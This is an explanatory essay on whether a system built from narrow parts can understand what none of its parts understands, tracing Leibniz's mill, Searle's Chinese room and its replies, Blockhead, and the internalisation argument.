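# Can a system made of narrow parts understand what none of its parts understands?

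## What it means to say that a whole understands

Many systems do things that none of their parts can do. A mechanical clock keeps time, but its spring only pushes, its balance wheel only swings, and its escapement only lets a gear advance by one tooth at each swing. Philosophers have argued for three centuries about whether understanding could arise in a similar way, in a system whose components each do one limited job and understand nothing of the subject. Their examples include an imaginary room that answers questions in Chinese, a real bank whose employees each knew part of the facts, and the large language models behind today's chatbots.

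### Two questions in one phrase

To say that such a system "understands its whole" can mean that the system, taken as a whole, understands a subject such as French or chess. It can also mean that something, inside or outside the system, understands how the system's parts fit together.

Whether a system understands its subject is a separate question from whether anyone understands how the system works. A clockmaker can say what each wheel in a clock does for the others, yet nobody thinks the clock understands time. A speaker of French understands French, although none of her neurons does and neither she nor any neuroscientist can trace in full how the neurons manage it. So an engineer who cannot work out how a machine gets its results has learned something about the limits of her own understanding, but very little about whether the machine understands its subject. A complete wiring diagram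 would not settle that either. Some systems may also work well without understanding anything or being understood by anyone.

### Competence, knowledge and understanding

Competence means reliably getting a kind of task right, whatever produces the success. A pocket calculator is competent at square roots.

Knowledge differs from understanding and can take little effort to acquire. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Understanding* (2021) gives the example of someone who knows that it is raining because she has opened her eyes, but who may have no idea what causes rain or when it will stop. Understanding is usually harder to acquire, and what one understands has a structure. In an example from the philosopher Duncan Pritchard, in the same entry, a person learns from a reliable source that the moon's gravity causes the tides. She now knows the cause, but she doesn't understand the tides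 until she sees how the pull moves the water, and she will probably keep asking questions until then. Linda Zagzebski, another philosopher discussed there, points to people who can sex a day-old chick without being able to say how they tell. We may grant that they know the chick's sex, but it would be much odder to grant that someone understands the American Civil War if he could not describe how any part of it depended on any other.

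Understanding, then, is a grasp of how the elements of a subject depend on one another, which shows in explaining, predicting and handling new cases. In *A Polyphonic Conception of AI Understanding*, Queloz and Beckmann (2026) describe a doctor who consults an AI model about a perplexing patient. The model has scored 95 per cent on a benchmark of medical diagnosis, which is evidence of competence on cases like those in the test. But it could have achieved that score through shortcuts, and she asked the model because her patient is unusual. She wants to know whether its answers depend on the causes of the disease or only on which words tend to appear together in medical writing.

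The difference between memorising and understanding has a mathematical side, which Freeborn (2026), in *A Model of Understanding in Deep Learning Systems*, takes from information theory. Let $D$ be a set of observations, $H$ a hypothesis about them, and $L$ the length in bits of the shortest description of either. The hypothesis achieves real compression only if

$$L(H) + L(D \mid H) < L(D).$$

Stating the hypothesis and whatever it leaves unexplained must take less space than listing the observations. A lookup table fails this test because it is itself the list, and it grows with every new case. Freeborn adds that passing the test is not enough. A program that sorts photographs by their backgrounds also compresses its data, but it has learned nothing about the objects in the foreground.

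On Freeborn's account, understanding comes in degrees. The astronomer Tycho Brahe could forecast the position of Mars by interpolating between his own measurements. Johannes Kepler derived the positions from an ellipse with the Sun at one focus, and Isaac Newton derived the ellipse from an inverse-square law of force. All three could predict where Mars would be, but Newton's model also accounted for Kepler's.

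### Three accounts of understanding

One account takes understanding to be a grasp of connections. Beckmann and Queloz (2025) start from this account in *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* and trace it to Ludwig Wittgenstein's phrase "seeing connections". Jonathan Kvanvig describes understanding as grasping the explanatory and conceptual links between pieces of information. The account is weak because philosophers disagree about what grasping consists in. Grimm (2005) complained in *Understanding as an Epistemic Goal* that what the seeing or grasping involves is "usually left to the imagination".

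A second account treats understanding as a cluster of abilities to explain and apply, rather than as a grasp. A mechanic who understands engines can make sense of one she has never seen. Alison Hills, whose view is described in the Stanford Encyclopedia's entry on understanding, gives a moral example. A person can accept on someone's word that it is right to give to charity because we owe help to the very needy, and still have only a vague idea of how the two claims are connected. Someone who understood the connection could draw further inferences from it.

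On the third account, to understand a system is to know what would happen if things in it were different. The system can be drawn as a map in which each point is a quantity that can change and each arrow shows what depends on what. Someone who understands the system can imagine changing one quantity and say which others would change and which would not. *Towards a Benchmark for Scientific Understanding in Humans and Machines* (Barman, Caron and colleagues, 2024) proposes a common framework for measuring understanding in people, in machine-learning models and in people aided by models, and uses what-if questions as one of its tests. *A Contextual Approach to Technological Understanding and Its Assessment* (2025) applies the test to artefacts by asking how a device would behave if someone changed its design. Such questions are a good way to find out whether someone grasps how a system's parts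 fit together. Both works treat right answers as an indicator of understanding, which is a weaker claim than that understanding consists only in giving right answers.

Accounts that define understanding as an ability, or as knowing what would happen if something changed, can apply to a group or a machine without further argument. An engineering firm can tell a client what would happen to a bridge if the river rose by two metres, even if none of its engineers could have worked that out alone, and the client can check the answer. The account that defines understanding as grasping connections is harder to apply. If grasping a connection just means being able to use it, this account is no different from the other two. If it means an inner act of seeing, someone has to show that a firm or a program can perform that act.

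Even on the less demanding accounts of understanding, a good result is not enough. Queloz and Beckmann imagine a jury that works in relays, with fresh jurors every morning who know only the notes that earlier panels left. The jury reaches a verdict, though no juror ever had a comprehensive grasp of the case. Even if the verdict is right, we can't tell from it whether the jury could say if it would have convicted without the second witness. That depends on what is in the notes and whether the last panel can put them together. Queloz and Beckmann raise a further difficulty about language models. A person who can explain something can usually also predict it and reason about it, so we infer one ability from the other. In a model, different internal mechanisms may serve these tasks, which makes the inference unsafe, so each ability needs its own test.

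### Understanding without consciousness?

None of the three accounts mentions experience, unless "seeing" connections implies it. John Searle, the philosopher who devised the Chinese room, thought that accounts without it leave out the main thing. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Chinese Room Argument*, he held that a computer responds only to the shapes of symbols, while a mind responds to their meaning, which he considered subjective and bound up with consciousness. By 2010 he was summarising his argument as a proof that running a program is not sufficient for consciousness or for intentionality (a state's being *about* something), though according to the entry, the original 1980 argument does not directly support that restatement. *Consciousness, AI, and the Limits of Scientific Explanation* (2026) defends a related view, that understanding is a felt grasp, that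 it requires someone to feel it, and that science conducted from the outside is not equipped to detect it.

Feeling that you understand something is a poor guide to whether you do, though. The psychologist Frank Keil found that people often think they understand how a helicopter gets its lift or how pedals drive a bicycle when they are badly mistaken. Henk de Regt, a philosopher of science, concludes that the feeling is neither necessary nor sufficient for understanding. These points count against treating the feeling as proof, but not against the more modest claim that only a conscious being can understand anything, whatever it feels at the time.

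Critics of the modest claim imagine a creature that talks and acts exactly as we do but has no experiences. If consciousness is the criterion, this creature understands no English, and nobody who dealt with it could find that out. The critics think the criterion therefore marks no real difference. A defender can accept the result, as *Consciousness, AI, and the Limits of Scientific Explanation* in effect does, and then neither side has further evidence to offer the other. *The Role of Rigor in Artificial Intelligence* (2026) similarly attributes the whole dispute about AI and understanding less to disagreement about the facts than to different assumptions about what understanding requires. It seems best to separate the question of whether a group or a machine explains, predicts and copes with new cases, which can be tested, from the question of whether it also has experiences, which Searle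 considers decisive.

### Functionalism

The main theoretical support for crediting wholes with understanding is functionalism, the view that something is a mental state because of its causal role, not because of what it is made of. The standard comparison is to a doorstop, which can be a wooden wedge, a brick or a full suitcase, as long as it holds the door. Likewise, a state is pain if injury causes it and it leads to wincing and a wish for it to stop, whether it occurs in human nerve tissue or in an alien's very different body.

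If that is right, it cannot matter in principle whether an understanding system is made of neurons, transistors or clerks. On Freeborn's account, which is in this spirit, a system understands a property of its target if it contains an adequate model of the target, the model tracks the property without memorising it, stable links tie the model's terms to the things they stand for, and the system can use the model to derive the property. This definition does not rule out machines, but it does not establish that any particular machine qualifies. Functionalism likewise leaves open whether a given system has the right causal roles. Since those roles include the relations between a system's internal states, a functionalist can also deny that a giant table of ready-made answers understands anything, however good the answers are.

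### From parts to wholes and back

Two mistakes in reasoning come up throughout the debate. The fallacy of composition is to infer that a whole has or lacks a property because its parts do, such as concluding that a wall is light enough to carry because every brick in it is. Someone who argues that a system cannot understand because none of its components does risks this fallacy. The fallacy of division is the reverse inference, from the whole to its parts, such as concluding that the oboist can play Beethoven's Fifth because the orchestra can. Someone who argues that a system plainly understands, so some component of it must understand, risks this second fallacy.

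Inferences from parts to whole are sometimes sound. In everyday physics, the mass of a wall is the sum of the masses of its bricks and mortar, and the same materials in a heap weigh the same. But a bacterium is alive although none of its molecules is. Grinding it up kills it, even if every molecule remains in the test tube, because its life depended on how the molecules were arranged and how they interacted.

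Understanding seems more like life than like mass, in that a whole can have it when its parts do not. Even Searle agrees, since he holds that brains are machines and that brains think, and he does not suppose that single neurons do. A lack of understanding in the parts therefore does not rule out understanding in the system. But most arrangements of molecules are not alive, and someone who claims that a particular system of such parts understands still has to say what is special about their arrangement.

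### Leibniz's mill

Gottfried Wilhelm Leibniz gave the puzzle its first classic statement in section 17 of the *Monadology*, which he began in 1714. He imagined a machine that could think, feel and perceive, enlarged in proportion until a person could walk into it as into a mill. The visitor would find only parts that "push one another", in the translation that *Leibniz's Mill Argument Against Mechanical Materialism Revisited* quotes, and nothing that explained a perception. By perception he meant any state, conscious or not, that represents many things in one. He concluded that perception belongs only to simple substances, which have no parts, and not to composites or machines.

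Leibniz has a defence against the charge that he commits the fallacy of composition. Nine sections earlier, he asserts that "what is in the composite can come only from its simple ingredients". If that premise were true, every property would behave roughly as mass does, and his conclusion would be hard to resist. The example of life is a reason to doubt the premise.

He also has an argument that does not need the premise. A visitor to an enlarged clock would see nothing but wheels too, yet with patience she could work out from the wheels why the hour hand goes round once in twelve hours. Leibniz's claim is that no amount of patience will take the visitor in the mill from shapes and motions to a perception. This is a stronger point than a slip about parts and wholes, and many people still find it persuasive. But it concerns what the visitor can explain, and Leibniz draws from it a conclusion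 about what the machine can have. A visitor to an enlarged human brain would be just as lost, while the owner of the brain went on perceiving. (Leibniz would have answered that a soul without parts was doing the perceiving there as well.)

### Three questions for every case

The thing said to understand may be, for example, a person inside the system, the program that person follows, the group, or the physical system as a whole. People who seem to disagree are sometimes talking about different things. Roger Schank, whose story-reading programs prompted Searle's argument, credited the computer with understanding in the title of a 1978 paper and credited the program in the text.

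Anyone who claims that a whole understands what its parts do not has to name particular abilities that only the whole has, such as explaining a result or coping with a changed situation. A large output is not enough, because it may be only the sum of many small outputs, as the weight of a wall is the sum of the weights of its bricks.

The parts of a system can work side by side without using each other's results, or each can use what the others have found to change what it does. Integration is the degree to which one part's results are available to the others and shape what the whole does. The visitor in Leibniz's mill could hardly judge integration by inspecting the parts one at a time.

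## A room that answers questions in Chinese

The visitor in Leibniz's mill only watches the machinery, but Searle (1980), in *Minds, Brains, and Programs*, imagined doing the machinery's work himself. He was arguing against what he called strong AI, the view that a suitably programmed computer literally understands things and that its program explains how people understand them. He did not object to using computers as tools for testing theories of the mind, which he called weak AI.

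### The three batches of symbols

Searle used as his example the programs that Roger Schank and his colleagues at Yale had written to answer questions about short stories. In one story, a man orders a hamburger in a restaurant. It arrives burned to a crisp, and he storms out without paying or leaving a tip. Did he eat the hamburger? Any reader will answer no, though the story doesn't mention it. The answer changes to yes if the man is very pleased with his hamburger and leaves the waitress a large tip. Schank's programs could give the same answers as people because they contained general information about what happens in restaurants, in a form called a script.

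Searle then imagines being locked in a room. He knows no Chinese, and he isn't confident that he could tell Chinese writing from Japanese writing or meaningless squiggles. People outside give him a large batch of Chinese symbols, then a second batch with rules in English for correlating it with the first. They then give him a third batch, with more English rules for correlating it with the first two and for choosing which symbols to hand back. The rules identify every symbol by its shape alone. Nobody tells him that the people outside call the first batch a script, the second a story, the third questions, the symbols he hands back answers, and the English rules a program.

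The same people also give him stories and questions in English, which he answers in the ordinary way. In time he gets so good at following the rules, and the programmers get so good at writing them, that his Chinese answers look just like a native speaker's, and someone reading them outside the room would find them as good as his English ones. He knows that the English story is about a hamburger, but he has no idea what the Chinese story is about.

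The idea of a person doing a computer's work by hand predates Searle. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy recounts that Alan Turing wrote in 1948 of a "paper machine" for chess, a list of simple written instructions that someone could follow without knowing how to play, or even that he was playing. Searle added the question of what the person following the instructions understands.

### The argument in four steps

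The argument runs as follows.

1. If strong AI is true, there is a program for Chinese such that anything that runs it thereby understands Chinese.
2. The man in the room could run any such program.
3. He would still understand no Chinese.
4. Therefore strong AI is false: running a program is not enough for understanding Chinese.

Searle applies the conclusion to Schank's computer, which on his view has nothing that the man lacks. He accepts that understanding comes in degrees, and says he follows stories less well in French than in English, and even less well in German. But he insists that some things, such as cars and adding machines, clearly understand nothing, and he counts the computer among them. If people mean only that the computer understands in the way an automatic door "knows" when to open, he thinks there is nothing to discuss.

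Schank used "understand" in a technical sense, to mean that his program could build a linked chain of causes representing what happened in a story. A program can do that without knowing what a hamburger is, and by 2015, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia's entry, Schank was denying that any computer understands what people tell it. So the dispute that matters is about whether any possible program could understand. Schank's programs could answer only a few kinds of question, but Searle's argument is meant to cover every program anyone could write, including one that could talk about anything.

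### The systems reply and the cleaner

Before Searle published the example, he tried it on researchers in artificial intelligence. He reports that the reply at Berkeley was that the man is only one part of a larger system, which also includes the ledger of rules, the scratch paper and pencils for his calculations, and the stores of Chinese symbols. On this view, the system understands the story even though the man doesn't. In terms of the four steps, its proponents deny that the man runs the program. They hold that the whole system runs it, and that the man's role is roughly that of a processor in a computer.

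Searle's main answer was that the man could memorise the entire system and still understand no Chinese. He also objected that the reply begs the question. The only reason he could find for saying that the system understands was that it used a program to give the right answers, but the dispute was about whether that is enough.

Copeland, in *The Curious Case of the Chinese Gym*, agrees with Searle about this but still rejects the argument. His version distinguishes a labourer called Joe Soap from the System, whose replies come out of the slot. Searle asks Joe whether he understands the questions, and Joe says no. But Joe is only one part of the System, and the question was whether the System understands. Asking the System would not help, because it would say in Chinese that it understands, and nobody in this dispute accepts its word as evidence. Searle infers that because handling symbols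 does not enable Joe to understand Chinese, it does not enable the System to understand Chinese either. Copeland compares this with arguing that because Bill the cleaner has never sold pyjamas to Korea, the company he works for hasn't either.

The company may never have sold any, but Bill's record is no reason to think so. In the same way, the room may understand nothing, but Joe's ignorance doesn't establish that. Copeland claims only that Searle's inference commits the fallacy of composition, not that the System understands. He thinks the System doesn't understand when the program is Schank's, so in that case he accepts Searle's conclusion but rejects the argument for it.

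Robert Damper, in *The Chinese Room Argument: Dead but Not Yet Buried*, finds the distinction less useful than Copeland does. In a later version of the example, a clerk has no taxable assets in Japan but his organisation may still have some. Damper objects that a room is nothing like an organisation, which the law creates precisely so that it can hold assets on behalf of people. But Copeland needs only one case in which an argument of the same form leads from a truth to a falsehood, not a resemblance between rooms and companies. A company is such a case, whatever the law's reason for letting it hold assets.

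Damper also points out that if the systems reply holds only that understanding *could* belong to the whole, it already contains Copeland's point. That seems right, but people who give the reply usually mean that the room does understand Chinese, which is a stronger claim and needs evidence.

### Is the man even the right thing to ask about?

According to the Stanford Encyclopedia's entry, Margaret Boden thinks that Searle looked for understanding at the wrong level. People see bean-sprouts and understand English. Their brains make this possible, but computational psychologists do not say that the brains themselves see or understand. Searle, in his room or inside a robot's head, plays the part of the brain, so expecting him to understand Chinese is a category mistake, like expecting a runner's leg muscles to win the race. Boden also points out that the story misleads readers by putting Searle,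 a conscious agent, in the place of a computer's processor, which is not one. Readers naturally adopt his point of view and overlook the rest of the system.

Searle would not accept the division of labour between people and brains. Copeland reports that Searle finds it no odder to say that his brain understands English than to say that his stomach digests pizza. If Boden is right, however, we should expect the man to understand nothing, and his ignorance is no evidence for or against strong AI. But if understanding belongs to people and not to brains, someone still has to show that it can belong to a room. In her own version, the candidate is a robot that moves about and perceives things, which is much more like a person than a room is.

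### A possible world where symbols acquire meaning

*A Logical Hole in the Chinese Room* (Shaffer 2009) tries to strengthen the systems reply so that it no longer begs the question. It sets out the Chinese room argument in nine steps. The first six describe the room: the occupant knows no Chinese, knows English, receives Chinese strings, has English rules for pairing them, has English rules for returning some in response to others, and performs just like a fluent speaker. The seventh step is that if all of this is possible together, then syntax (the handling of symbols by their form) is not sufficient for mental content. The last two steps are that all of this is possible together and that syntax is therefore not sufficient for mental content.

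Shaffer grants that the occupant lacks the mental states of a Chinese speaker, but he sees no reason to infer that syntax is insufficient for such states. A world could be like ours but have one more law of nature, by which meaning emerges from any sufficiently rich system of syntax, much as liquidity emerges from molecules. The description of such a world contains no contradiction, and everything in Searle's story could be true there. A defender of strong AI can therefore reply that Searle has not ruled out such worlds, without claiming that the room understands Chinese.

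Nute (2011), in *A Logical Hole the Chinese Room Avoids*, answered that the charge depends on misinterpreting the modal scope of a major premise, that is, how much of the sentence a word like "possibly" or "necessarily" governs. If "syntax is not sufficient for meaning" means that meaning arises from syntax in no possible world, Shaffer's extra law would refute it. But the premise could also mean that syntax does not guarantee meaning, because there could be syntax without it. Shaffer's world is not a counterexample to this weaker claim, because meaning there depends partly on an additional law of nature.

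Searle needs only the modest claim. *Is the Brain's Mind a Computer Program?* (Searle, 1990) describes strong AI as the thesis that a computer with the right program *must* be thinking, because there is nothing more to thinking than that. Searle grants that it is logically possible for a computer's hardware to give off consciousness as it gives off heat, though he considers the idea scientifically out of the question. But to establish the modest claim he needs a case of symbol handling with no understanding anywhere, and his room is such a case only if the whole room fails to understand. The modal argument therefore still faces the gap that Copeland found.

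### Do stomachs understand?

Searle also objected that the systems reply would justify attributing understanding to things without minds. If an input, an output and a program in between are grounds for saying that the room understands, they are also grounds for saying that his stomach does. He argued that the stomach, heart and liver all process information at some level of description, and so run any number of programs. He thought a theory of the mind should at least explain how minds differ from these organs.

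Searle also anticipated the objection that the room takes in information while the stomach takes in food. He replied that the Chinese symbols carry no information for the man in the room. Only the programmers and the people who read the answers treat them as information, and they could treat food and its products the same way.

A supporter of the systems reply can answer that it doesn't have to attribute understanding to everything that runs a program. A functionalist can point out that the room and a stomach have different causal roles, since only the room answers questions about stories.

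The best answer to Searle's remaining point, about interpretation, comes from a related debate. In the 1990s Searle went further and argued that anything can be given a computational interpretation, so that even the molecules in a wall could count as running WordStar, an early word-processing program. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia's entry, David Chalmers, Ned Block and John Haugeland replied that a system runs a program only if it would also have gone through the appropriate other steps had the input been different. Passing through a series of states that someone can match to the program's steps is not enough.

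The same test distinguishes the room from the stomach. An interpreter could decide that yesterday's lunch stood for the story of the burned hamburger and that the result of digesting it stood for "no". The same code would then have to work for the story with the large tip and for every question after that. With a real stomach it would soon fail, unless the interpreter worked out each answer herself and adjusted the code to fit. The people outside Searle's room don't adjust the code, because Chinese speakers had already settled what the symbols mean.

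So the room differs from a stomach in a way that doesn't depend on who is looking, but that difference may not be enough for understanding. A machine that answers enquiries about train times also correctly answers questions in a code its users agreed on beforehand, and few people would say that it understands travel.

### A table of answers and a program that works them out

The room can answer questions in Chinese and the man can't, so the whole has an ability that this component lacks. To support the systems reply, someone would have to show that this ability amounts to understanding, and good answers alone don't show that. A machine passes Turing's test if a judge communicating by teletype can't distinguish it from a person. Block describes the test as a behaviourist definition of intelligence. His objection to behaviourism is that what someone is doing depends on what produces their movements.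 The same motions might be a throw or, with a different mental cause, a dance to get ants off.

Block also imagined a machine that would pass the test using a giant lookup table. The machine, usually called Blockhead, stores a sensible response for every possible conversation up to some fixed length. At each turn, it finds the entry for the conversation so far and prints the response stored there. Almost nobody thinks that this is understanding. The machine never uses one entry to work out another, so if someone corrupted the entry for the burned hamburger, the entry for the burned steak would be unaffected.

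Searle's room doesn't have to work like that. To answer the question about the hamburger, the man has to combine the script, the story and the question, and a change in any of them can change the answer. That is a degree of integration, and it comes from the rules, so the kind of rules matters.

Choi (2026), in *A Quantitative Definition of Intelligence*, argues that the rulebook cannot be only a table of questions and answers. Anyone who converses in Chinese can be asked to add or multiply numbers of any size, so a table with an entry for every such question would be infinitely long, but the rulebook has finitely many pages. If the room can answer all of these questions, the rulebook must contain a method, such as adding digit by digit and carrying, that gives correct answers to questions nobody listed. Choi adds that conversation about history, geography or hypothetical cases is open-ended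 in the same way.

He turns this into a measure. Let $N(S)$ be the number of independent outputs that a system $S$ can produce, meaning roughly that none of them helps to predict another, and let $C(S)$ be the length of its complete description in bits. Its intelligence density is

$$\mathcal{I}(S) = \frac{\log N(S)}{C(S)}.$$

A table for multiplying single digits has 100 entries of about 7 bits each, so its ratio is $\log_2 100 / 700$, or about 0.01. The ratio falls towards zero as the table grows to cover larger numbers. A general method of multiplication has a fixed length however large the numbers become, so its ratio rises without limit. Choi says that a system whose ratio rises in this way *knows* its domain and that a table only memorises.

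The argument depends on an examiner who can ask about any number. Real conversations end, and a person asked to add two numbers of a million digits each would decline, so a machine could decline too without revealing that it is a machine. Blockhead only had to handle conversations of limited length, so the proof about infinity does not rule it out. Choi also argues that the table would be too large. A vocabulary of 10,000 words allows $10{,}000^{100}$, or $10^{400}$, strings of 100 words. A table with a 100-word response to each would take up about $10^{403}$ bits, and the observable universe contains only about $10^{80}$ atoms. Blockhead is logically possible, but nobody could build it, so we can be confident that anything we actually meet that converses well on open-ended subjects is doing something other than looking up whole conversations.

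That gives the systems reply some support, because it rules out the most obvious way the room could appear to understand without understanding. But a rulebook might contain a general method for arithmetic and only stock phrases about restaurants. A pocket calculator also uses a general method, within the limits of its display, though we would normally credit it only with competence. Choi leaves understanding for separate treatment.

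Unexpectedly, he also attributes the knowledge to the rulebook rather than to the room as a whole, because the rulebook contains the method. He accepts that something has to carry the method out, and a book that nobody is following does not add anything, so in practice his view differs little from the systems reply.

Changing the story would provide better evidence. Suppose the hamburger is burned but the customer hasn't eaten for three days, or he leaves a large tip because the waitress is his sister. Someone who understands restaurants can say what is now likely and why. If the room could do the same for many unforeseen changes, and inspecting its rules showed that they used the same information about food, money and annoyance to produce all these answers, that would be good evidence that it grasps how the elements of such stories depend on one another. Searle's description doesn't settle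 whether his room would pass. He stipulates that its answers are as good as a native speaker's and leaves the rules to the programmers.

### The luminous room

In 1990 Searle restated his case in *Scientific American* as a short argument from three axioms. The philosophers Paul and Patricia Churchland responded in the same issue with an argument of the same form. In *Could a Machine Think?* (1990), they imagine someone presenting their argument to the physicist James Clerk Maxwell, soon after he suggested in 1864 that light consists of electromagnetic waves.

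| | Searle's argument | The Churchlands' parallel |
|---|---|---|
| Axiom 1 | Programs are purely formal, or syntactic | Electricity and magnetism are forces |
| Axiom 2 | Minds have contents, or semantics | The essential property of light is luminance |
| Axiom 3 | Syntax alone neither constitutes semantics nor suffices for it | Forces alone neither constitute luminance nor suffice for it |
| Conclusion | Programs neither constitute minds nor suffice for them | Electricity and magnetism neither constitute light nor suffice for it |

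The critic supports the third axiom with an experiment. A man stands in a dark room and waves a magnet up and down. According to Maxwell, this produces electromagnetic waves, so the room ought to light up, but it stays pitch-black. Maxwell was still right, because the man's hand is too slow by a factor of about $10^{15}$, and the waves it makes are far too long and too weak for human eyes to see. Maxwell could truthfully have said that the room was full of a very feeble sort of light, but people in the 1860s would have laughed at him.

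The Churchlands agree with Searle that his room doesn't understand Chinese, but they conclude that the room's appearance is no guide to whether symbol handling could ever constitute understanding. We imagine a man with a ledger, working at a speed and on a scale at which we may be unable to recognise what a program does. Intelligent people have made this mistake before. Bishop Berkeley could not see how waves in the air could constitute sound, and Blake and Goethe could not see how small particles could constitute light.

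Daniel Dennett argues that speed matters in itself, because a creature that takes months to work out what is happening around it is not intelligent in any practical sense. Tim Maudlin disagrees, and a comparison in the Stanford Encyclopedia's entry seems to favour him, at least about understanding. If we met aliens who thought a thousand times faster than we do, we would not conclude that we had never understood our own languages. The luminous room does not depend on Dennett's claim, since it requires only that our impressions are unreliable at unfamiliar speeds and sizes, which is hard to deny. Damper similarly says that nobody knows what it would be like to carry out such a program by hand, because doing so is far beyond any human being.

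Searle answered that the comparison fails. Physicists can explain light by electromagnetism because electromagnetic waves have physical effects. Symbols considered simply as symbols have none, apart from bringing about the next step when the program runs. Someone who appeals to the physical effects of the hardware has abandoned strong AI, since on that view the hardware doesn't matter.

Searle's critics think his argument overlooks that a running program is a physical process, in which one state causes the next, while a program on a shelf does nothing. In Chalmers's parody, recipes are syntactic, syntax is not sufficient for crumbliness, and so nobody can make a crumbly cake by following a recipe. Supporters of strong AI hold that it doesn't matter whether a computer is made of silicon or water pipes. They can still hold that the pattern of causes matters, since silicon and pipes can share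 one. The Churchlands wanted to leave it to research whether any such pattern is enough for understanding. On their reading, Searle's third axiom already carries "90 percent of the weight" of his conclusion, and the room was supposed to be the evidence for that axiom.

### Where would the meaning come from?

When accused of begging the question, Searle replied that he hadn't argued much for the third axiom because he took it to be a logical truth. That claim is too strong, but the worry behind it survives Copeland's objection. The example of the cleaner and his company shows that we can't infer anything about the room from the man, but Searle's premise applies to the room directly. He says that if matching shapes gives a man no access to what the shapes mean, it gives the room none either. The ledger, the paper and the stores of symbols contain only more shapes and more rules about shapes,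 and it isn't clear how combining them would give the room access to what "hamburger" means.

Searle supports the point with another story. The man gets bored and decides to treat the symbols as moves in a game of chess, while a woman looking in through the window decides that they are predictions about the stock market. Searle thinks there is no answer to the question of what the room is really about, because the symbols have only the meaning that people give them.

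The test that separated the room from a stomach would also rule out most such interpretations, because the next symbols to arrive would turn out to be an illegal move. It may not rule out all of them. Suppose the rules treat the symbols for "hamburger" and "sausage" in exactly parallel ways. Then someone could swap the two meanings throughout and every answer would still make sense, so nothing inside the room would determine which symbol stands for which food. William Rapaport has long argued that a symbol can get its meaning from its links to other symbols. In a richer rulebook these links would differ more and allow fewer swaps, but it is doubtful that they could ever prevent them all.

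A child learning Chinese has an advantage over the computer because she has seen hamburgers, and perhaps eaten one, while the people around her used the word. The robot reply, which Searle heard at Yale, is that the computer could have the same advantage if it were put inside a robot with a television camera, arms and legs, which could move about, hammer nails, eat and drink. One of the computer's symbols would then regularly occur when a hamburger was in front of the robot, and would help guide the robot's hand towards it.

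Searle answered that the reply gives up the idea that understanding is only a matter of handling symbols, because it adds causal relations with the outside world. He also repeated the experiment with himself inside the robot in place of the computer. Some of the symbols he receives come from the camera, and some of those he hands out move the robot's legs, but he doesn't know this. To him they are just more symbols and more rules, and he still understands nothing.

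The observation is correct, and it counts against strong AI as he had defined it. The experiment is less convincing because it again tests only what the man understands. The robot might see something even if the man can't tell which symbols come from the camera, for the reason Copeland gave about the room. Jerry Fodor accepted in 1980 that running a program is not sufficient for having beliefs and desires. But he argued that even if a man in the robot's head is the wrong kind of connection between the symbols and the world, another kind might be right. He admitted that nobody knew what the right kind was, and he later moved away from this version of the reply.

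Damper gives an everyday example of what connecting a computer to the world can do. Car makers replaced the mechanical control of an engine with a computer that senses the engine's condition, simulates the old mechanism, and adjusts the fuel mixture and timing. With its sensors and controls, the simulation does the job of the mechanism it simulates. The driver doesn't have to interpret its outputs as being about fuel, because they change the fuel mixture. This answers the complaint that a computer's symbols have meaning only to the people who use it. But an engine controller doesn't understand engines, so being connected to the right things can be at most one of the conditions for understanding.

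Two theories of meaning lie behind this exchange. Around the time Searle was writing, many philosophers came to think that words get their meaning partly from causal connections with the things they refer to, whatever goes on in the speaker's head. Searle thought instead that meaning depends on consciousness, and anyone who agrees with him will think the camera adds nothing relevant. Stevan Harnad thinks symbols need a connection to the world through senses and movement, but he still holds that such a robot could lack the feeling of understanding. Those who accept the causal theory have a different problem with the original systems reply. The robot is a better candidate for understanding than the room, and if that is because it deals with hamburgers, then it was a mistake to credit understanding to a room that has only ever exchanged symbols through a slot.

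## A man who has memorised the rulebook

Copeland's objection works because the man is only one part of the room. Searle answered the systems reply by moving the other parts into the man's head. The man memorises the rules in the ledger and all the Chinese symbols, and he does every calculation mentally. He no longer needs the room, so he can work outdoors. When someone hands him a story and some questions in Chinese, he still writes out the right answers, and he still doesn't know what the Chinese word for "hamburger" means. The whole system is now inside the man, so Searle concludes that if he doesn't understand Chinese, the system can't either.

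This is the internalisation argument. Searle felt somewhat embarrassed to give it, because he thought the systems reply too implausible to need an answer. He also used it against the proposal that the computer should simulate the firing of the neurons in a Chinese speaker's brain. He imagined a man opening and closing valves in a network of water pipes, with one connection for every synapse, until the Chinese answers come out at the far end. Searle argued that the man and the pipes together don't understand Chinese either, because the man could do all the "neuron firings" in his imagination.

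No human being could do any of this. Restrepo, in *Computers, Persons, and the Chinese Room. Part 2*, starts from an estimate that 10 billion neurons perform $10^{16}$ operations a second. If the man in the room had to move one centimetre for each operation, he would have to travel $10^{11}$ kilometres a second, far faster than light. If he memorised the rules, he would no longer have to move, but he would still have to perform every operation. Searle's argument doesn't depend on whether a person could actually do it, since he needs only a case that is possible in principle.

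The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy compares the argument with a later thought experiment by Andy Clark and David Chalmers, in which a man called Otto is losing his memory and makes up for it by writing things down in notebooks. If Otto can keep an ability by moving information out of his head, Searle's man should be able to gain one by moving information in. That seems right, because the man outdoors can answer every question that the room could answer, and it would be odd if the room had understood Chinese only while its rules were on paper. So if nothing understands Chinese once the man has memorised the rules, nothing understood it before. But the man's own ignorance isn't enough to show that nothing understands Chinese without a further premise.

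### The premise Searle left out

Copeland points out that the argument is valid if Searle assumes two things:

1. The system is part of the man.
2. If the man can't understand Chinese, no part of him can.

The second assumption is in effect that a man understands whatever any part of him understands. Searle gives no argument for it. He originally argued from a part to the whole, but here he argues from the whole to a part, which risks the fallacy of division.

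In Copeland's counterexample, fanatical researchers kidnap a man, strap him to a couch and wire his skull to a keyboard and a screen. Into a small area of his cortex they load a program that proves theorems of tense logic, a branch of logic that deals with past and future. His cortex has so much spare capacity that he loses none of his own abilities. The researchers type in formulas, and the program's output appears on the screen. The man watches but can't understand it, so a part of him can prove theorems that he can't.

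Searle would undermine his own argument if he insisted that the man can now prove them because a part of him can. We do talk about some organs this way, and say that a man digests his dinner when his stomach does. But the man in the cellar sincerely denies that he can do the proofs. If his denial isn't evidence, neither is the memorising man's denial that he understands Chinese, which is the only evidence Searle has.

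According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Copeland argued in a later paper that modules in our brains solve tensor equations (equations for quantities with several components) when we catch a cricket ball, though few cricketers could solve one on paper. Something in Searle's head might likewise understand Chinese although he doesn't. A sceptic could reply that the brain only behaves as if it were solving equations, as a planet does when it follows its orbit. That reply doesn't work for the man in the cellar, because the program there takes in formulas and proves them.

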